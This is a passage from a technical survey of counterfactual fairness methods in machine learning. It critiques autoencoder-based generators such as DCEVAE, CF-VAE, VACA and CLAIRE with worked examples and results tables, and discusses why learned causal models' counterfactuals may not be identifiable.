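For photographs of celebrities, Kim and colleagues treated the image as Y, its descriptive labels as X and the presence of a mustache as A. Mustaches are correlated with being male, but adding one to a woman's photograph should not make the rest of her face look male. In the published examples, DCEVAE kept the women recognisably female, while an ordinary conditional VAE made them look male. On a score for how well the generated face still matched the original person, DCEVAE got 0.33, the causal effect VAE 0.29 and the hospital model 0.23.

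However, a separate classifier found the requested mustache setting in only 49.7% of DCEVAE's images and at most 50.4% of those from the other two models. If half of the test faces had mustaches, a generator that made everyone clean-shaven would score 50%. Preserving a person's identity is also easier when the requested change often fails to appear.

### What happens if the division is wrong

If the modeller puts a feature in the wrong set, one of the single-latent failures returns. If the test score from the earlier example goes into X_r, switching A leaves the score at 5, and U_r keeps the influence of A because the discriminator allows U_r to be correlated with A. An audit based on these records would miss any unfairness that passes through the score. If birth year goes into X_d, the discriminator removes the ten-year difference from U_d, and the counterfactual for the woman born in 1982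 is a man born in 1972.

The division for Adult looks reasonable, but the model makes a stronger assumption about how the two sets are related. Integrating out the latents and Y gives

$$p(x_d, x_r \mid a) = \int p(x_d \mid a, u_d)\,p(u_d)\,du_d \int p(x_r \mid u_r)\,p(u_r)\,du_r = p(x_d \mid a)\,p(x_r).$$

Age would then carry no information about marital status among people of the same sex, which is false. Age would also have the same distribution for men and women, which contradicts U_r's purpose of keeping information correlated with A. This second problem arises because Kim and colleagues allow U_r to be correlated with A but give it a prior that does not depend on A. The encoder can still store the difference in age because that improves reconstruction, but the KL penalty discourages it. A prior for U_r that depended on A would solve this problem, and an arrow from X_r to X_d would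 let age influence marital status.

### The identification proposition

In the preprint, Kim and colleagues (2020) prove that DCEVAE recovers the counterfactual effect if it recovers the joint distribution of A, X, Y and both latents. The theorem for the causal effect VAE has the same condition, which is just as hard to check here. Ma and colleagues object more broadly that neural methods built on Kusner and colleagues' procedure have no theoretical guarantee of counterfactual fairness.

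A more specific problem is that the proof never infers the latents from a person's actual record. Instead, it identifies p(y | x_d, x_r, do(a = 1)) using the latents of people who have those features *and* A = 1. In the test-score example, let Y = V. A man who scores 5 has V = 5, so his outcome would still be 5 if he were a woman. But women who score 5 have V = 3, so the formula gives 3. This is the mistake of comparing people from different groups who have the same features. The benchmark could not reveal it because race and native country, which define its four groups, do not depend on sex.

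The proof also assumes that the latents have the same distribution whether A is set to 1 or observed to be 1. This is generally false if U_r is correlated with A, the case DCEVAE was designed for.

### CF-VAE and causal constraints among latents

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness*, want the latents themselves to have causal relationships. In their example, intelligence influences a person's career, and both influence salary. Their model, CF-VAE, needs a graph of a few such concepts instead of a graph of every feature:

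1. One encoder infers latents for A, and another infers U from X, with one coordinate for each concept.
2. A penalty pushes the coordinates of U towards independence.
3. The model combines them according to the graph, using U′ = (I − Cᵀ)⁻¹U, where C contains the strength of each arrow. If the only arrow runs from concept 1 to concept 2 with strength 1, then U = (3, 1) becomes U′ = (3, 4).
4. Another penalty, based on the cosine of the angle between U′ and the latents for A, is meant to keep information about A out of U′.

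The predictor uses only U′. Xu and colleagues prove that this predictor is counterfactually fair, but the proof assumes "perfect representation learning", in which U′ is a cause of X and not a descendant of A. In practice, the encoder computes U′ from X alone. In the red-car model, drivers from different groups with the same X have different values of U, so an encoder that doesn't receive A cannot recover U. Switching A also changes a driver's X, which changes U′ unless the encoder maps the old and new values of X to the same U′.

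The cosine penalty doesn't solve this. Suppose the latents for A are (1, 0) in one group and (−1, 0) in the other, while U′ is (0, 1) in one group and (0, −1) in the other. Every cosine is then zero, but U′ reveals A perfectly.

The published version, by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), acknowledges that no metric can measure counterfactual fairness on real data. As a substitute, the experiments invert each person's recorded A, leave the other features unchanged, and compare the predictions. These are the results with linear regression for law school grades and logistic regression for Adult:

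| Representation or method | Law school: RMSE | Law school: change in prediction | Adult: accuracy | Adult: predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features, including A | 0.865 | 0.660 | 80.2% | 6.8% |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.943 | 0.060 | 80.0% | 3.5% |
| VFAE | 0.932 | 0.035 | 78.5% | 6.2% |
| FFVAE | 0.933 | 0.032 | 78.5% | 6.2% |
| CF-VAE | 0.931 | 0.013 | 80.1% | 3.1% |

CF-VAE has the smallest changes, but the test detects only direct use of A. The insurer that uses only colour would get a perfect score of zero. CF-VAE should too, because its encoder for X never receives A. Its scores may be above zero because the latents are random draws, or because the code differs from the published equations.

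The law school results also cannot show any benefit from causal constraints, because every entry of C was zero, which made U′ identical to U. For Adult, Xu and colleagues set all three arrow strengths to 1 by hand. The transformation from U to U′ is invertible, so U′ contains the same information as U, and a linear predictor can undo the transformation. Any benefit must therefore come from how the constraints affect training.

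On simulated data, linear regression's error fell from 0.125 to 0.109 when Xu and colleagues added the causal constraints and the independence penalty together, so the result does not show which one helped. With a neural network as the predictor, inverting A still changed predictions by 0.070, compared with 0.106 for a network that used all the features.

### VACA and a graph built into the autoencoder

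*VACA* (Sanchez-Martin, Rateike and Valera, 2021) requires the modeller to supply the complete causal graph of the recorded variables. Each variable, including A, has its own latent. The encoder and decoder are *graph neural networks*, which pass information only along the graph's arrows, one arrow per layer.

The encoder has a single layer, so it infers each latent from the corresponding variable and its direct causes, as abduction would in a model without hidden confounders. The decoder needs enough layers for information to travel along the longest directed path. Suppose A affects Y both directly and through M. A one-layer decoder, which has no hidden layer, carries A's influence to Y only along the direct arrow, so fixing M doesn't change how Y depends on A. With a hidden layer, the influence also travels through M, and fixing M blocks that route. In simulations with a graph of this shape,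 the MMD between the true and generated results of interventions, multiplied by 100, was 48.5 with no hidden layer, 19.9 with one and 14.1 with two.

To generate a counterfactual, VACA replaces A's latent with one inferred from the new value of A, keeps the person's other latents, and decodes. If no directed path leads from gender to birth year, the birth year stays the same apart from reconstruction error. But VACA assumes there are no hidden confounders. If neither gender nor birth year causes the other and they have no recorded common cause, the model treats them as independent, even if they are correlated in the data.

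Sanchez-Martin and colleagues tested VACA on simulated data, so they could compare each generated record with the true counterfactual. The table shows the mean squared error, multiplied by 100.

| Simulated data | MultiCVAE | CAREFL | VACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three variables, linear equations | 87.4 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Three variables, non-linear equations | 82.3 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Loans, seven variables | 41.0 | 11.2 | 10.3 |
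| Synthetic Adult, eleven variables | 40.0 | 1.2 | 5.3 |

MultiCVAE trains a separate autoencoder for each variable, so errors in one variable can grow in its descendants. CAREFL uses an invertible network, which makes inference exact, and needs only a causal ordering of the variables. Sanchez-Martin and colleagues consider CAREFL and VACA similar on counterfactuals, but CAREFL's error on the synthetic Adult data was less than a quarter of VACA's. For whole populations, VACA's generated data matched the true distributions more closely than CAREFL's on all four datasets.

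To make fair predictions, the modeller drops A's latent variable and trains a classifier on the others. Sanchez-Martin and colleagues tried this on the real German credit data, using Chiappa's causal graph and treating sex as A. They measured unfairness as the difference in a person's predicted probabilities when their sex is changed, again multiplied by 100.

| Inputs to a support vector machine | Unfairness |
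|---|---|
| All features | 14.0 |
| All features except sex | 13.3 |
| Only features unaffected by sex | 0.14 |
| VACA's latents, without the one for sex | 0.51 |

The classifier that used the latents performed almost as well as the one that used all the features, with F1 scores of about 71 and 72. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. Age is the only listed feature that sex does not affect in this graph, so a classifier that uses only age should have an unfairness score of zero. Its unfairness score was 0.14, which indicates how much error VACA's reconstructions add.

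VACA supplied both the latents and the counterfactual records used to audit them, so the audit could miss an error in the causal model. Dropping A's latent also doesn't guarantee that the other latents contain no information about A. The encoder uses sex to infer the latents for the features that sex affects, and VACA has neither an independence penalty nor a discriminator to keep information about sex out of those latents. Sanchez-Martin and colleagues warn that counterfactuals may not be identifiable, and they leave the effects of hidden confounders and of mistakes in the graph to future work.

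## Counterfactual generators built for training fair predictors

A predictor that uses inferred latents needs the encoder every time it scores a new applicant, and it is only as fair as those latents. Several later methods instead use the autoencoder during training to generate counterfactual records, and penalise differences between the predictions for a person's real and generated records. A lender can then apply the predictor directly to an applicant's recorded features. The hospital study's paired-prediction penalty was a partial version of this approach, since it compared predictions but never passed a generated record to the predictor.

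### An adversary in place of MMD

*Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness*, by Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2020), uses the same causal graph as the hospital study, in which A and U both influence X and Y. It also keeps most of that study's VAE, but replaces the independence penalty. An MMD penalty has to compare the latents of separate groups, which is impractical if A is continuous, because very few people share any exact value. Grari and colleagues instead train an adversary, with parameters ψ, to predict A from U:

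$$\min_{\text{VAE}}\,\max_{\psi}\;\; R + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{MMD}\big(q(u),\,p(u)\big) + \lambda_2\,E_q[\log p_\psi(a \mid u)].$$

R is the weighted reconstruction loss for the record and the outcome, as in the hospital model. The adversary tries to raise the last term by predicting A well, and the encoder tries to lower it by removing information about A.

The predictor h then minimises its ordinary loss plus λ times the average of (h(x̃) − h(x′))². The decoder generates x̃ from the inferred u and the person's real A, and x′ from the same u and another value of A. If A is continuous, training draws the other value uniformly, because drawing it from the population would rarely test unusual values. Another version trains an additional network to find the values of A at which the two predictions differ most.

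To measure leakage, the paper estimates the highest correlation between any function of U and any function of A, which is zero only if U and A are independent. The estimates come from a neural network, so they may be too low.

| Dataset | A | No penalty | MMD penalty | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Bank | Age | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
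| Simulated car insurance | Age | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The adversary reduced dependence more than MMD did on all four datasets but still left a good deal of it. Withholding A from the encoder lowered the adversary's dependence figures on the three real datasets to between 0.17 and 0.25. On Adult, withholding A also raised the error in reconstructing income from 0.0009 to 0.0329, so the latent had probably lost some useful information too.

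The insurance data are the most useful test because the experimenters wrote the equations and could compute each customer's true counterfactuals. Five latent variables, such as aggressiveness and inattention, influence four features, such as average speed and horsepower. In the version with binary A and Y, the gap is the average squared difference between the logits of the two predictions.

| Generator used to train the predictor | Accuracy | Gap, generated counterfactuals | Gap, true counterfactuals |
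|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 0.143 | 0.184 |
| VAE without an independence penalty | 95.9% | 0.076 | 0.133 |
| VAE with MMD | 99.3% | 0.089 | 0.156 |
| VAE with an adversary | 93.2% | 0.0001 | 0.0014 |

The predictor trained with the adversary's counterfactuals was much fairer than the others. It was also the least accurate, so part of its advantage may come from a stronger fairness penalty rather than better counterfactuals.

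When age and cost were continuous, the predictor's gap was 0.0014 on generated counterfactuals but 0.2013 on the true ones. The true gap without training was 1.125, so training removed about 82% of the unfairness, though it appeared to remove over 99% when measured on the generated counterfactuals. Some of the remaining gap could be random noise, if the experimenters redrew the noise in the features for each true counterfactual. Choosing the hardest values of A gave nearly the same result, 0.2000.

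On real data, researchers can measure the gap only on generated records. On the Adult dataset, this gap fell from 0.0114 to 0.0002 and accuracy fell by half a percentage point, but the true gap could be much larger.

### CLAIRE and the missing causal graph

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, present CLAIRE, a method for cases in which nobody can supply a causal graph. They accept that counterfactual fairness is impossible in principle without any causal model, and make two general assumptions in place of a graph:

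- No other variable causes A.
- If a feature directly causes Y, the distribution of Y given that feature is the same in every group. For other features, it may differ between groups.

In an example used to explain CLAIRE, education affects salary, and salary affects which car a person buys. Car type helps predict salary, but CLAIRE should ignore it because it is an effect of salary and the relationship between the two may vary by group.

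The second assumption can fail even in a simple model. In the policing example, X = 2A + U and Y = U + X, so neighbourhood directly causes recorded arrests. Since U = X − 2A, people in the same neighbourhood have Y = 2X − 2A. The relation between X and Y therefore differs between groups, even though X causes Y.

CLAIRE has four steps:

1. An encoder infers latents from X and Y, without A. Either an MMD penalty (CLAIRE-M) or an adversary (CLAIRE-A) pushes the latents towards independence from A.
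2. For each person and each value of A, the decoder generates 20 records and averages them.
3. Another network turns X into a representation, and the predictor uses only that. A penalty on the cosine distance pulls the representations of the real and averaged records together.
4. An invariance penalty checks whether multiplying a group's predictions by a number slightly different from 1 would reduce that group's error. This discourages the use of features whose relation to Y varies by group.

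Cosine distance ignores length, so the representations (1, 0) and (3, 0) count as identical even though the predictor can treat them differently.

A more serious limitation is that the predictor never receives A. Suppose the generator is perfect and X = 2A + U. A driver with A = 1 and X = 5 would have X = 3 if A were 0, and a driver with A = 1 and X = 3 would have X = 1. A fair predictor that sees only X must therefore give the same output for 5, 3, 1 and so on, even though these drivers have different values of U. A predictor that also receives A can avoid this by using X − 2A, which equals U. With several features, a predictor without A can use combinations in which the influence of A cancels, such as the difference between two test scores that A raises equally, but this discards whatever the scores have in common.

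The experiments on real data used race as A. The gap is the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of predictions when everyone's race is set to one value and the distribution when it is set to another. This is roughly how far the predictions must move to turn one distribution into the other.

| Predictor | Law school: RMSE | Law school: gap | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
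| Same prediction for everyone | 0.952 | 0 | 74.5% | 0 |
| All features | 0.896 | 65.7 | 81.5% | 5.22 |
| All features except race | 0.909 | 10.1 | 80.9% | 1.98 |
| Inferred latent, with an assumed graph | 0.932 | 0.019 | 74.5% | 0.025 |
| CLAIRE-A | 0.910 | 0.018 | 78.0% | 0.023 |

The gap of 65.7 is very unlikely to be in grade units, because the typical error is 0.9, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. CLAIRE was about as fair as the latent-based predictor and more accurate. On the law school data, it was almost as accurate as the predictor that merely omitted race, so removing the influence of race seems to have reduced accuracy very little. The comparison is uneven, though, because CLAIRE uses neural networks and the other predictor is a linear regression.

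The gaps also depend on causal graphs that the experimenters treated as true. For the law school data, they used Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 model, in which neither GPA nor LSAT causes first-year grades. CLAIRE assumes that the relation between such non-causal features and Y may be unstable, but it has no other features to use here.

In a simulation with known equations, an incorrect causal graph made the latent-based method less fair. When the graph treated a consequence of Y as a cause, the gap rose from 3.07 to 3.79, compared with 2.58 for CLAIRE-A. Omitting the effect of A on a feature harmed small groups more. The gap between the two largest groups rose from 1.10 to 1.24, but the gap between the largest group and a group with 5% of the people rose from 2.55 to 3.62.

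The latent-based method had a gap even with the correct graph. One likely cause is that the noise in one feature had a standard deviation of 0.5 in the largest group and 2 in one of the smallest. Based on that feature alone, a person one point above the value expected for their group gets an estimated U of 0.8 in the largest group and 0.2 in the smaller one. The estimate therefore depends on A, as in the law school discussion.

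### Averaging over both worlds

CLAIRE has to learn to ignore the differences between two records. Zuo and colleagues combine the records so that the differences cannot matter. Their representation is

$$R = \big(s(x, x'),\; u\big),$$

where x′ is the counterfactual record and s is a *symmetric* function, meaning that s(x, x′) = s(x′, x). They use the average.

For the driver with A = 1, X = 5 and U = 3, the counterfactual X is 3, so the average is 4. In the counterfactual world, the recorded X is 3 and the generated one is 5, so the average is still 4. Both values are descendants of A, but changing A only swaps which one is recorded and which is generated, and the order doesn't affect a symmetric function. Any predictor that uses R is therefore counterfactually fair if the causal model is correct and U stays fixed. This is the theorem behind the law school results described earlier.

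If U determines both records, their average adds no information beyond U. For the driver, the average is U + 1. It can still help a simple predictor. In the paper's simulation, X contained the sine of a latent variable, which a linear regression cannot compute from the latent variable itself. Adding the average reduced the mean squared error from 0.787 to 0.474.

On Adult, with sex as A and DCEVAE as the generator, the results were as follows.

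| Method | Accuracy | Average change in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 81.7% | 0.229 |
| Ordinary classifier trained on generated records | 80.5% | 0.185 |
| Penalty on the difference in predictions | 79.1% | 0.082 |
| U and non-descendants only | 78.6% | – |
| U and the average record | 79.3% | 0.016 |

The second row is DCEVAE's own method, which removed only about a fifth of the effect. This supports the earlier concern that a classifier without access to the latents can reintroduce unfairness. The difference penalty might have done better with more tuning, since the experiment tried only one weight, 0.002. On the law school data with the same generator, the penalty changed predictions by 0.099 on average, slightly less than the 0.108 for the average record.

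Zuo and colleagues also describe a version for path-specific fairness, which keeps features on the permitted paths at their recorded values and averages only the rest. When they permitted effects through education in the Adult experiment, the average change along the other paths was again 0.016.

Zhou and colleagues average the predictions instead of the features. Given any predictor φ, they use

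$$\hat{Y} = P(A=a)\,\varphi(x,a) + P(A=a')\,\varphi(x',a').$$

If the counterfactual records are correct, a person and their counterfactual get the same weighted average, so the result is counterfactually fair no matter how biased φ is. If U can also be recovered exactly and φ is the most accurate predictor possible, no other counterfactually fair predictor has a lower expected error.

The same paper calculates the minimum error that fairness adds. For squared error, it is the variance of A multiplied by the average squared difference that A makes to the expected outcome when U is fixed. In the policing example, Y = 2U + 2A. With groups of equal size, the variance of A is 0.25 and the squared difference is 4, so the added error is 1. The weighted average reaches this minimum because it predicts 2U + 1 for everyone and is always off by one point, which gives a squared error of 1.

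Both averaging methods need the generator whenever they score a new person, so its errors affect each prediction directly.

### A penalty on whole distributions

Kher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* that earlier penalties only approximate counterfactual fairness. The definition compares two distributions of predictions, but according to the paper, earlier work used the squared error between their means. That error can be zero even when the distributions differ, as with two normal distributions that have mean 0 but different variances.

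To compute their own penalty, they infer many possible values of U from one person's record and generate records from them under two values of A. They then measure the squared MMD between the two sets of predictions, which with a suitable kernel reflects any difference between their distributions.

The criticism is fair for a method that averages before comparing, as CLAIRE does with its 20 records. But Grari and colleagues compare predictions one value of u at a time, which is stricter than the definition. Suppose a person's record leaves U with a standard normal distribution:

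- If the prediction is U when A = 0 and 2U when A = 1, both means are 0, but the average squared difference is 1. The older penalty detects the problem.
- If the prediction is U when A = 0 and −U when A = 1, the distributions are identical, so the MMD is zero and the definition holds. The average squared difference is 4, because the prediction changes for almost every possible value of U.

The MMD penalty therefore enforces the definition as written, while the older penalty protects each possible version of the person. *FairPFN* (2025), a model for tabular data, also holds the unobserved factors fixed and reports the absolute differences between individual predictions.

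Kher and colleagues generate counterfactuals with a neural causal model, in which a neural network represents each equation in the causal graph. Another network samples U given X and A, and the method does not assume that U can be recovered exactly. They acknowledge that the true distribution of U given the record is unknown, and that errors in estimating it may lead even a model built on the right graph to generate incorrect counterfactuals.

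They add two training terms to reduce the problem. The first requires that, when everyone's A is set to the same value, the generated records as a whole resemble the real records of people with that value. This requirement is correct when nothing confounds A, but it checks the records only as a group, not each person's counterfactual. The second, which is optional, favours counterfactuals close to the real record, because many models can satisfy the other terms equally well. This preference is an assumption about people that the data cannot confirm.

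The paper's comparison with earlier work is narrow. It uses the simulated insurance data and the neighbourhood crime data, with 1,794 neighbourhoods for training and 200 for testing. The paper trains every predictor with the new generator and varies only the fairness penalty, so the comparison does not show whether the new generator is better than the older one. To compare the penalties, it plots accuracy against unfairness, fits a straight line for each penalty and compares the areas under the lines, but gives no table of figures. The new penalty performed best, but the unfairness measure has the same formula as that penalty.

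### How generator errors reach the predictor

All of these methods treat the generator's output as a person's counterfactual. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound on the unfairness caused by the generator's error. If φ changes by at most L per unit change in the record, and the generator's error never exceeds ε, the averaged predictions for a person and their true counterfactual differ by at most Lε.

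A predictor trained with a penalty can still treat a record and its true counterfactual differently, because the penalty relies on generated counterfactuals. If the predictor gives the same output for the real and generated records, and the generated record is within ε of the true counterfactual, its outputs for the real record and the true counterfactual differ by at most Lε, where L is the most the output can change per unit change in the input. For example, if predicted grades change by at most 0.1 per LSAT point and the generator is wrong by up to 3 points, a predictor with a measured gap of zero could have a true gap of 0.3. Further training of the predictor does not reduce ε, which nobody can measure without the true counterfactuals.

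Making the latents independent of A doesn't guarantee a small ε either. Take the model X = 2A + U again, with U standard normal, and suppose the encoder receives only X and stores only the distance between X and 1. This latent has the same distribution in both groups, so neither an adversary nor an MMD penalty can rule it out. For the driver with A = 1 and X = 5, the distance is 4, which is consistent with X = 5 or X = −3. In the group with A = 0, −3 is about 3,000 times as likely as 5, so the decoder will almost always generate −3, although the true counterfactual is 3.

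A predictor that outputs the distance from 1 gives 4 for both the real and the generated record, so it incurs none of the penalties described above, but it gives 2 for the true counterfactual. The population check in the neural causal model would also fail to detect the error, because the generated records as a whole match the real ones in the other group. Even CLAIRE's gap would be zero if an auditor computed it with the true equations, because the predictions have the same distribution whichever value of A everyone has.

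Yuchen Ma and colleagues designed their generative adversarial network with this ambiguity in mind. (Their paper is separate from the one that introduced CLAIRE.) They prove that if A affects a single feature, and that feature always rises or always falls with its noise, the data allow only two counterfactuals. For the driver, these are 3 and −3. They train several generators and penalise the predictor using the one that makes the predictor look least fair. This protects against choosing the wrong counterfactual if the generators include both, but it limits the predictor further because the predictor must give the same output for all three records.

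To see how errors affect different methods, Zhou and colleagues added random noise to the true counterfactuals and latents in simulated data. More noise generally made the methods less fair and less accurate, and averaging the predictions worked best at every noise level. They also trained a generative model on the law school data and treated its output as the truth, so they knew the correct counterfactuals but could hide them from the methods. When they trained the predictor on estimated counterfactual records labelled with each person's real outcome, averaging again worked better than Zuo and colleagues' method.

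Some newer designs avoid a separate encoder. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) uses a causal normalizing flow, a single invertible network that follows a causal graph. Running the network backwards recovers its noise variables exactly, which removes the error from approximate inference. But the counterfactuals can still be wrong if the fitted network differs from the process that generated the data. Kher and colleagues say that other encoder-decoder generators, including one based on diffusion models, also implicitly assume invertibility.

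Generali Lince and colleagues adjust a trained predictor's outputs without changing the predictor. They rank each person's prediction among those for people in the same group with similar U, then replace it with the average of the predictions at that rank across all groups. Their bound on unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of records, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data. The guarantee assumes that U is known, so it does not cover errors in estimating U. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends counterfactual fairness to methods that output a set of possible outcomes instead of a single prediction.

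*Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) defines counterfactual fairness by changing A and keeping every other feature the same, so it needs no generated records. In its insurance example, two policyholders who differ only in the sensitive attribute should pay the same price. The test is therefore free of generator error, but like the test of CF-VAE, it detects only direct use of A.

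## Two causal models that fit the same data and disagree about fairness

Two causal models can fit the same data equally well and still give different counterfactuals for the same person, so a predictor can be fair under one model and unfair under the other. For the same reason, collecting more records does not necessarily reduce the error in a generator's counterfactuals.

Let A be a coin flip, and let U be standard normal and independent of A. Model 1 is the red-car equation, X = 2A + U. Model 2 is the same when A = 0, but X = 2 − U when A = 1. Since U and −U have the same distribution, both models predict the same data. In each, X is normal with variance 1, and its mean is 0 when A = 0 and 2 when A = 1.

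For a person with A = 0 and X = 1, both models infer U = 1, but they differ in what happens when A changes.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual X | 3 | 1 |
| X − 2A, actual record | 1 | 1 |
| X − 2A, counterfactual record | 1 | −1 |

The predictor X − 2A is counterfactually fair under model 1 because it equals U whether A is 0 or 1. Under model 2, it equals U when A = 0 and −U when A = 1, so switching A reverses the sign of everyone's prediction. The average squared change in a person's prediction is 4, twice the average squared difference between the predictions for two people chosen at random.

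Model 2 could describe a real workplace. Suppose X is a performance rating and U is assertiveness, which managers reward in group 0 and penalise in group 1. An assertive person in group 0 with an above-average rating would have had a below-average rating if they had been in group 1.

### Why training does not detect the difference

Both models give every record the same probability, so we cannot use the likelihood to choose between them. We cannot use the ELBO either. Suppose the decoder in the noisy model X = 2A + U + e uses −U instead of U for the group with A = 1. The best encoder mean for the driver with X = 5 then changes from 1.5 to −1.5, but the reconstruction term and the KL penalty stay the same, so the ELBO does too.

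An independence penalty is zero under both models because U is standard normal in each group. X − 2A is also standard normal in each group, so it satisfies demographic parity whichever model is true. In both models, A raises X by 2 on average, so a test of average effects would not distinguish them. Randomly assigning A would not distinguish them either, because nothing confounds A and the experiment would reproduce the distributions already in the data.

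The example is adapted from *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023), which uses it to warn against trusting learned counterfactuals. In the original version, U is uniform between 0 and 1, and a record of −0.9 in one group becomes 0.1 under one model and 0.9 under the other. The paper assumes a known causal graph and no hidden confounding.

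### Matching people by rank

The usual way to exclude model 2 is to assume that X rises with U in both groups. Since U has the same distribution in both, a person then keeps the same rank when A changes. If F₀ and F₁ give the share of each group at or below a given value, the counterfactual for someone in group 0 is

$$x' = F_1^{-1}(F_0(x)).$$

A person in group 0 with a value of 1 is higher than 84% of that group. In group 1, a value of 3 is higher than 84% of the group. Model 2 reverses the ranks, so it gives this person a group 1 value of 1, which is higher than only 16% of that group.

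Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that the data fix the counterfactuals under these conditions:

- U has one dimension and is independent of A.
- X is continuous, with a smooth and strictly increasing distribution function.
- The equation for X is smooth and rises with U at every value of A.

An equation that decreases with U at every value of A works equally well, because replacing U with −U throughout changes no counterfactual. The direction just has to be the same in every group. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) states this condition loosely, as an equation that is either strictly increasing or strictly decreasing for each value of the cause. Taken literally, this wording allows the paper's own counterexample, which increases with U in one group and decreases in the other. Yuchen Ma and colleagues did not assume a common direction, so their theorem left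 two possible counterfactuals for the driver, 3 and −3.

De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025) say in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* that preserving ranks matters for fairness because it stops people from overtaking one another when A changes. But that ranks are preserved is an assumption about how A works, and it is false in the assertiveness example.

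### How rotations bring the problem back

The theorem covers only a one-dimensional U. Suppose there are two test scores and two independent standard normal latents, and each score equals its own latent plus 2A. Plotted against each other, the latents form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation about its centre, so another model can rotate the latents in group 1 before adding 2 to each score and fit the data just as well. The counterfactuals for a person with A = 0 and scores of 1 and 0 are as follows.

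| Rotation in group 1 | Counterfactual scores |
|---|---|
| None | 3 and 2 |
| 45° | 2.71 and 2.71 |
| 90° | 2 and 3 |
| 180° | 1 and 2 |

These rotations alone allow any point on a circle around the group's average scores. Requiring each score to rise with its own latent does not solve the problem, because a 45° rotation still meets that requirement. The first score becomes 2 + 0.71U₁ − 0.71U₂ and the second becomes 2 + 0.71U₁ + 0.71U₂.

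Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman turn this into a general impossibility result that holds even if the modeller knows the causal graph, nothing is confounded, the data are unlimited and training is perfect. If U has two or more dimensions and no assumption restricts the form of the equation, they construct another equation that fits the data exactly but gives different counterfactuals. The new equation matches the true one for some values of the causes. For the others, it rotates U before applying the true equation. The construction fails only if rotating U doesn't change the output, and then one dimension would have been enough. They assume that U is Gaussian, without loss of generality, because a modeller can transform other continuous latents into Gaussian ones.

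The result depends on the dimension of U, even with only one feature. Suppose X = U₁ in group 0 and the model has a second, unused latent U₂. Rotating the latents by 90° in group 1 gives X = 2 − U₂, so a person's actual X gives no information about their counterfactual X. This is a serious problem for VAEs, which usually have several latents (128 in the hospital study) and a Gaussian prior that rotation leaves unchanged. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues include the graph-based autoencoder VACA among methods that cannot support causal claims because nobody has shown that their counterfactuals are identifiable.

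Their solution uses *optimal transport*, which turns one distribution into another while moving points as little as possible. In each group, they choose the map from latents to features with the smallest average squared movement. For the two test scores in group 1, that average is 8 without rotation and 9.17 with a 45° rotation. In the original example, it is 4 for model 1 and 8 for model 2, so the rule selects model 1.

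De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the map is unique if U is independent of the causes and has as many dimensions as X, and if both distributions have positive, bounded densities on bounded convex regions. The modeller still has to choose the distribution of U. Yes-or-no features, which made up nearly all of the hospital records, have no density. The researchers suggest adding slight random noise to such data, but the noise would determine the ranking of patients with identical entries. The data also support the rule no more than they support Kher and colleagues' preference for counterfactuals close to the real record.

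Sometimes another recorded variable can replace the assumption. In the original example, suppose that parental income, Z, raises U by the same amount in both groups. Under model 1, X then rises with Z in both groups, while under model 2 it falls with Z in group 1, so the data can distinguish the models. According to De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, earlier work proved a version of this result for several dimensions, provided that the equation is invertible and Z changes the distribution of U strongly enough. The modeller still has to assume that Z affects U in the same way in both groups.

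### How much error is tolerable

Non-identifiability would matter little if every model that fitted the data gave similar counterfactuals. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman argue that exact identifiability is often too strict a demand, since a small error may be acceptable in practice. They propose a way to estimate the error:

1. Train a model on the data as usual.
2. Train a second model to fit the data equally well while disagreeing as much as possible with the first model's counterfactuals.
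3. Treat the largest disagreement as the first model's worst-case error.

They tried this on a simulated relationship between the thickness and brightness of handwritten digits, which meets the conditions of the one-dimensional theorem. The second model's fit worsened as soon as training pushed its counterfactuals away from the first model's, so the counterfactuals were identifiable.

In a simulation with two latents, the second model still fitted well until the average squared disagreement reached about 1. On the simulation's scale, 1 is roughly the average squared change that the intervention makes to the record. The possible error was therefore about as large as the error from leaving the record unchanged. Models 1 and 2 give the same ratio because their counterfactuals differ by an average squared distance of 4 and, in model 1, switching A changes X by a squared distance of 4. Because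 the search may miss the worst model, finding a small disagreement is weaker evidence than finding a large one.

*CEPAE* uses approximate counterfactuals to estimate what a drug's sales would have been if its patent had not expired, and a company can probably plan with a rough figure. A lender, however, needs to know how much an error in the counterfactual changes its predictions. In the original example, the predictor X − 2A changes by the full error. For the person with X = 1, the two models' counterfactuals for X differ by 2 points, and so do the resulting predictions.

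*Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model* (2023) avoids testing fairness on generated records because it is hard to verify that they are trustworthy. It instead measures whether similar people get similar predictions (individual fairness), rather than whether a person and their counterfactual do.

### Bounds on counterfactual unfairness

*Partial identification* means reporting every answer that is consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. Suppose a lender approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, and nothing confounds A. Each person belongs to one of four types: approved in either group, rejected in either group, approved only in group 1, or approved only in group 0. The share of people whose decision depends on A could then be anything from 20% to 100%. If the lender assumes that nobody would be approved only in group 0, that share is exactly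 20%.

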